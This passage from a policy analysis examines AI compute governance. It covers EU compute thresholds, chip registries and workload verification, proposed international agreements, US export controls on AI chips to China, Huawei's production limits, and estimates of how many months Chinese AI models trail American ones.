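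The Commission still depends on developers for the compute figures. It accepts estimates with a margin of error of 30%, so a company that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 operations may have slightly exceeded the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that no existing regime had an independent technical way to check such figures or discover undisclosed runs. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaigners and researchers asked the EU to build the capacity to verify reported compute, but the AI Office may not have enough staff to do this. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the responsible unit as small and cites a recommendation to expand it to at least 160 people by 2030.

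Chip records could help here because officials can use them to calculate the most computation a developer could have done. Five hundred H100s running continuously for 90 days at their full 8-bit speed perform about 7.7 × 10^24 operations. If a company had no other chips, officials could rule out a larger run in that time without seeing its code. They could learn little from the same calculation for a company with 100,000 chips, which could have trained a notifiable model in three days or spent the whole year answering customers' questions.

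### Why training compute is a weaker guide to capability

With a given method, more training compute still reliably produces a more capable model, but models can now also use more compute on each answer, for example by reasoning at length or by trying many solutions and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that works this way. 758 H100s could perform 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold, in 39 days.

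Distillation weakens the link further. A developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, and the small model gains much of the large one's ability. Under the Commission's approach, the developer does not have to count the compute used to train the large model. Developers can also adapt an existing model.

A careful developer could train a leading model without reaching the threshold. DeepSeek's V3 was one of the best models of late 2024, yet the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported come to about 4 × 10^24 operations at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, less than half of 10^25. The Commission could still designate such a model, but only if it knew about it. As chips get cheaper and training runs grow, the threshold also covers more models that are far from the frontier. The Commission has to update the threshold when necessary, but it was still 10^25 in the July 2026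 text.

Even so, a developer can estimate compute before a model exists, whereas tests require a finished model. Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, defend compute as a pragmatic though indirect measure of risk, which regulators could combine with tests of what a model can do. The shift towards longer answers also weakens a training threshold more than a count of chips, because producing those answers takes chips too. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report that developers were using about four times as much compute to run models as to train them. According to *Beyond Training*, every existing threshold counts only training compute.

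### Registries, customer checks and verified workloads

A chip registry would record who owns each AI chip and where it is. Under the scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), manufacturers would give every advanced chip a unique identifier, and sellers and resellers would report each transfer. Random audits would check whether the chips were at their recorded locations. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would instead have owners and data-centre operators register their chips with a central regulator.

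No government runs such a registry, but outsiders have shown that much of the information exists. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. The data centres that house the chips are harder to find. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of the chips, though the group did not look for small sites.

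Avellar recommends that exporters use software to search company records for hidden owners and compare a customer's stated purpose with its actual business. A small property firm that wanted 5,000 chips for medical research would stand out. Cloud companies could check their users the same way if the law regulated access to their chips. Companies already run such searches, so the method needs no new technology. However, it screens customers before the sale and cannot show what they do later.

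The United States tried to go further in 2023, when President Biden ordered companies to report computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, about the speed of 100,000 H100 chips using 16-bit arithmetic. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Checking what chips compute is the hardest part of monitoring. In one design, a developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training and declares the data it used between them. An inspector picks an interval at random, repeats that stretch of training on trusted chips, and compares the result with the next saved copy. If the two match closely, the declared work probably took place. The inspector also has to account for the rest of the chips' running time, because the developer could use it for forbidden work. Meters on power and network cables could help, because training a model and using it to answer questions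 produce different patterns of power use and network traffic.

Inspectors, cameras and power meters are ordinary tools, and prototype location checks already run on H100 chips. No one has yet built a system that can verify workloads in a data centre whose owner wants to cheat, and Koopmanschap and Barten describe such methods as proposed but unfinished. MIRI, a Californian research institute, favours halting the race to more powerful AI. Its *Summary* (2026) expects simple ways of confirming which model an evaluator is testing to be available soon, but warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined state.

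### Agreements that rest on counting chips

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them. Seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a registry of chip locations. Three include export controls on AI chips, so most of their designers do not treat denying access to chips as essential to oversight.

The proposals differ on how much computing is dangerous. Two would ban training above 10^27 operations and another above 10^25. The strictest is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025). It would ban training above 10^24 operations and monitor clusters above the equivalent of 16 H100s, or two ordinary servers. Inspectors would continuously check how declared chips were being used. If the available methods could not verify this well enough, owners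 would have to switch the chips off.

An agreement to monitor AI development through chips has to keep monitored chips from doing forbidden work, bring every new chip under monitoring and find hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for hidden chips would fail first. Satellites can usually detect a site with 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. One automated system for classifying satellite images recognised every data centre in its sample above that size and missed every one below it. A site with 1,000 H100s has the kind of cooling found on hotels and supermarkets, and 100 H100s would fit in a shipping container.

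At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would reach the EU's threshold in 29 days, and 1,000 would break the draft treaty's ban in the same time. The detection limit comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But a deliberately hidden site would be harder for them to find too, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out one with 100,000 chips.

New chips are much easier to track than existing ones, because almost all of them pass through TSMC and three makers of high-bandwidth memory. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Each year without a registry adds to the number they would have to find.

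### Does denial help or hinder oversight?

Export controls have made some chips easier to count because they keep many of the best ones in the data centres of American and allied companies, which have legal departments and much to lose from breaking the rules. The controls also give BIS legal power over TSMC's output, a power that any chip registry would need.

Chip controls make China's chip supply harder to monitor. When a Chinese company replaces an Nvidia chip with one from Huawei, the new chip does not appear in American records or carry American location software. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that there had been "a paucity of orders" for the H200 while China built up its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If that industry grows, a registry based on TSMC's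 output will cover a shrinking share of the world's computing power.

Denying China chips also gives it reasons to refuse inspections. A complete Chinese declaration of its chips would include smuggled ones, and American prosecutors could use it to trace the sellers. An agreement might need to grant those sellers amnesty. Chinese regulators have already voiced suspicion that the H20 has back doors, and the kill switches in four of the eight proposals would strengthen that suspicion. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, urged the United States not to draw an "iron curtain" around AI and called for joint "guardrails and brakes", according to *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). His government has an obvious interest in looser controls, but it also genuinely distrusts American inspectors.

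Supporters of controls reply that China will accept inspections only if it gets something in return. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes restricting the most advanced chips to countries that join an agreement against excessively risky training. This resembles the nuclear bargain, in which states accept inspectors in exchange for access to civilian technology. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for both tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines (*China Pushes Back Against Anthropic CEO's Call to Curb Its AI* (2026)) and a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" that would need China's cooperation. An analyst quoted in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies.

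The bargaining argument works only if China wants the chips and the United States is willing to supply them. Weak orders for the H200 suggest that China may not want them. But Bessent also thought Chinese chips were "probably many years behind", and if so, Blackwell chips might still tempt China. The December defence bill would forbid selling those chips for at least 18 months, which would leave US negotiators with little to trade.

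Chip controls have not stopped the US and Chinese governments from talking. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, three days after BIS released its data-centre rule, and Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither agreement, as announced, gives either side a way to inspect the other's chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) points out that states may be unable to reach an agreement unless they can verify it. The two governments have not yet begun the harder negotiation over access to data centres.

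A bargain would also need to still work if a country later decided to leave. Scher and Thiergart doubt that shared export controls can be made to do this, since the country would keep the chips it had already received. Renting out chips in an inspected data centre outside China would avoid that problem. The November rule requires an American licence for such an arrangement, and officials could grant one on condition that the customer accepts inspection.

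## What the restrictions have changed

China has roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing power, yet its best models have usually been less than a year behind the American ones. Supporters of chip controls tend to cite the first fact and critics the second. Neither fact alone shows what the controls did, because money, engineering skill and the copying of American models matter too.

### China's share of computing power

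Based on customs records, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 72% of new AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. Measured by who owns the chips, China's share was smaller, at just over 5% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Each of the largest American cloud companies owned more, and China's share had fallen over time.

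Smuggling probably explains part of the difference. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had taken the equivalent of 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's computing power, which implies a total of around 2 million H100s. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, so China would have about 12%. These figures agree fairly well, but several draw on the same data. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats counts of Chinese systems as lower bounds because little information about them is public.

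These figures do not measure the total computing power available to Chinese developers. Epoch AI leaves rented chips out of its smuggling estimate, and a server in Johor counts as Malaysian in customs data even if a company in Beijing rents all of it. Nobody seems to have published a reliable total for rented compute.

China's small share of the world's AI compute is not enough to show that the controls caused it, because a region can also have few chips simply because its companies buy few. European companies have been free to buy H100s throughout, yet Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will hold only about 5% of the world's AI compute in 2031, against 15% for China. But Chinese buyers got a third of their chips from smugglers, so they clearly wanted more than the law allowed.

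The closest thing to an experiment came in spring 2025, when the US government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia's H20 revenue fell by $4 billion from one quarter to the next and that it sold none in China. Chinese officials had not yet told companies to avoid the chip, so the US decision must explain nearly all of the fall. Reported smuggling in roughly the same months came to at least $1 billion, about a quarter of the lost sales. Measuring the restrictions' full effect would require an estimate of how many chips China would have bought since 2022 without any restrictions, which the available counts do not include.

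### What Huawei can make

Huawei's best AI chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, does about half as many 8-bit calculations per second as the H100, which Nvidia released four years earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Adjusted for performance, Huawei's chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the upper end of the uncertainty range.

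Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's for running models than for training them. If the better version of Huawei's 950 costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two offer the same memory speed per dollar. Huawei also connects far more chips into one system than Nvidia does. But its own AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI.

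High-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit. Epoch AI built its 2026 estimate from the memory Huawei could get:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese factories can supply |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung stock from 2024 and memory smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

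A third of the chips therefore depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of this memory before the American controls of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia may make in 2028.

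Low transistor density also holds Huawei back. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors without EUV machines, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to. Some of Huawei's earlier success depended on foreign parts. A teardown of its leading 2025 chip found South Korean memory and TSMC dies.

The case that US controls changed Chinese companies' behavior is quite strong. The companies stockpiled a component just before the United States restricted its export, and Huawei then designed a version of its main chip that does without it. Huawei probably wouldn't have done so if it could still order from Samsung. It is still unclear whether the controls also made China's own industry grow faster. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was using about 5,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025, and analysts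 expect 100,000 in 2028. The controls may have caused some of that growth, but the AI boom would have caused some too. A fair test would compare it with the growth in Chinese production of chips that foreign companies could still sell to China, which Epoch AI's model isn't designed to do.

Published claims have both understated and overstated the restrictions' effect. *Huawei Executive* reports a claim from August 2025 that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American curbs, but the production figures contradict this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still make less than half as much as Nvidia. On Epoch AI's figures, that increase would take Huawei to nearly four times Nvidia's 2026 output.

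### How many months behind

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models range from six weeks to eight months, largely because they rest on different tests. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) treats models as students sitting the same exams. Its method assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the model's capability and the task's difficulty:

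Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − capability) ÷ 400))

CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek's V4 model at 800 for capability in April and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On a task V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time. V4 was about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, but on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 was only about two months behind.

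CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, as BIS does, so its finding deserves some scrutiny, but it chose its tests before seeing the results. The two answers may differ because developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not. V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100% on a public set of mathematics problems, but V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78% on an unpublished test in which models rewrite software in another programming language.

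In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared a newer model from the Beijing company Z.ai with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Moonshot, another Beijing developer, then released Kimi K3, which the blogger scaling01 placed on two indexes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). The index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis gives a lot of weight to short coding tasks and work as an agent, while Epoch AI's index adjusts for the difficulty of each test, much as CAISI does.

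| Model | Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | CAISI's tests | about 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 | Tests DeepSeek reported | about 2 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's tests | about 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's tests of hacking skill | about 4 |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch AI's index, estimated by scaling01 | about 5 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index, estimated by scaling01 | about 1.5 |

Users rate the Chinese models even more highly. Kimi K3 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for text in a ranking based on users' votes, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) put the gap at 6% in June, and the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October. Such percentages are easy to misread, since V4's three-point deficit in mathematics was also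 "about 3%" but the model was eight months behind overall.

The trend matters more than any single estimate for judging the controls. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The mid-2026 estimates that adjust for difficulty fall between four and eight months. So the gap in models has not widened, although Chinese companies' share of the world's chips has shrunk. However, these estimates stop in July, and American companies have released stronger models since then. The estimates also compare release dates, so they miss any lead American companies have in unreleased models.

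### What else could explain the gap

Moonshot may have had American chips when it developed Kimi K3, a model close to the frontier. According to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused the company of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, and using others in Thailand. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. If Kratsios is right, the model is evidence that some chips got past the controls, so it shows little about what developers can do without those chips.

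He also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. He said the company switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection, and distinguished this from legitimate distillation. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, so Fable's answers could have shaped the last stages of training but hardly the whole model. Moonshot could have used older American models for longer.

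There is some indirect evidence that Moonshot used distillation, which here means training Kimi K3 on the answers of American models. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found Kimi K3 well below the newest leading models at hacking tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. American models refuse many hacking requests, so a model trained on their answers would have fewer examples to learn from. But Moonshot may also have put less work into hacking skills.

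Measuring what distillation contributes would require training the same model twice, once with answers from American models and once without. Only the developers could do that at full scale, and none has published the result. scaling01 thinks distillation accounts for some of the Chinese progress but says no outsider knows how much. Followers also have an easier task because the leader has already shown which directions work.

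Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but it is late. People familiar with the company told Reuters that this is partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at blocking distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The American rule on rented compute took effect only on 19 November, so it can explain little of the delay so far, though one source said it could push the launch into 2027.

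Moonshot expects a larger effect. It has been releasing a major model about every six months, and people familiar with the company said the interval could grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute. If each release arrived five months behind the American frontier, a six-month interval would leave Moonshot's newest model 11 months behind just before its successor appeared. A one-year interval would leave it 17 months behind.

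This forecast comes from anonymous sources and assumes a complete loss of access, which the November rule does not impose. It is still unusual evidence, because the sources are close to a company that has reason to play down its dependence on American chips. Blocked distillation and scarcer compute arrived within months of each other, so if Chinese releases later slow down, it will be hard to separate their effects.

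DeepSeek's experience supports the view that Chinese chips are not yet a full replacement. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. But the delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China set out to check that claim in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*.

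Money also explains part of the gap. Private investment in American AI came to $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), and Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. Z.ai's 2025 revenue of $105 million would have bought about 2,600 B300s. Z.ai can raise far more than that from investors, but a company of its size would have trained on fewer chips than OpenAI under any export law. The controls may cause some of the shortage of money, since a developer with fewer chips cannot serve as many paying customers.

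Scarcity may also have made Chinese developers more efficient. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. Comparing Chinese developers that have plenty of chips with those that have few could show whether scarcity was the cause, but the companies rarely disclose which chips they have.

### What the controls have cost

H20 sales fell by an amount equal to about 12% of Nvidia's data-centre computing revenue that quarter, though that revenue was still 50% higher than a year earlier. Nvidia recovered a little of the loss by selling about $650 million worth of H20s outside China. By 2026 the loss was harder to define. CNAS (2026) found that production had become the binding limit on the supply of AI chips, as demand was growing faster than factories could expand. If another customer is waiting for every chip, refusing a Chinese order costs Nvidia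 only the difference in price.

Lost revenue could still reduce research. Nvidia's research spending rose from $8.7 billion in fiscal 2024 to $12.9 billion in fiscal 2025, but it might have risen faster with Chinese sales. The best way to measure the effect is to compare companies that lost Chinese customers to the controls with similar companies that did not. Federal Reserve economists and academic colleagues did this in 2024 for American export controls in general. They found that affected suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value and that their profits and employment fell. These results make research cuts plausible, especially at smaller suppliers, but do not measure such cuts for AI chips.

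China had required licences to export gallium and germanium since 2023. In December 2024, one day after BIS announced its controls on memory, it banned exports of both metals to the United States. The timing leaves little doubt that the ban was retaliation. The harm to European manufacturers is much less clear. It could be estimated by comparing the output of firms that need these metals with that of similar firms that don't, but nobody seems to have published such a study.

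Sales at ASML, the European company with the most to lose from the restrictions, have kept growing, from €27.6 billion in 2023 to €32.7 billion in 2025. ASML might have sold more without the Dutch licensing requirements, but measuring how much more would require records of refused and abandoned orders, which are confidential.

European buyers of computing power may even have gained a little. After the November rule, data centres in Asia began looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, and the price of renting a B300 fell 7% from its end-of-October level, to $7.19 an hour, according to an index cited by The Business Times. The departure of Chinese customers is a likely cause, and prices in places that never had many of them would help to confirm it.

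### Each side's predictions

Those who want tighter controls predict that Huawei cannot fill the gap, and so far they have been right. They also predict that selling China more chips would help its developers catch up. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more AI compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. That second prediction cannot be tested against events, because only about 20,000 H200s are known to have arrived by August 2026, equal to roughly 2% of Huawei's output for the year.

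Their third prediction, that a shortage of chips will eventually leave Chinese models further behind, has not come true yet. An early test will be Moonshot's next major model, which would appear in about January 2027 at the company's usual pace, but not before July if losing overseas compute has the effect Moonshot expects. A better test would compare developers that relied on overseas data centres with those that have their own chips in China, which would remove some of the effect of blocked distillation. The rule is only weeks old, so that comparison is not possible yet.

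Supporters of managed sales predict that selling American chips to China legally will hold Huawei back. This looks doubtful in 2026, because memory limits Huawei's production much more than a lack of customers does. IFP, a Washington think tank, makes a similar point and adds that China can create demand for Huawei's chips whatever Americans sell. The prediction is more persuasive over a longer period. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them, partly because Chinese software is unreliable. Without Western chips, they will find the faults in Huawei's software and help to fix them. Repeated measurements of how fast the same Huawei Ascend chip trains the same model would show whether this is happening, but too few results from real use are public.

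Supporters of European self-reliance predict that dependence will hurt Europe when other governments restrict supply. This happened with cheap car chips in 2025, but it has not happened with AI chips, because Washington dropped its worldwide licensing plan before it affected any European buyer. It is too early to say whether subsidised factories would prevent such harm, because the Chips Act has not materially reduced Europe's dependence. Comparing carmakers that had a second approved supplier during the Nexperia shortage with those that had none would help answer that question. The Commission would be well placed to make the comparison, but companies did not have to give it the data.

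China's embassy in Washington predicted in July 2026 that further American measures would bring "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains, Chow reported. The total supply of AI chips has not suffered. World capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. The worst disruption was in car parts, after China's own export ban. The warning may prove more accurate for China itself, which Epoch AI estimates is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in chip supply as the United States.
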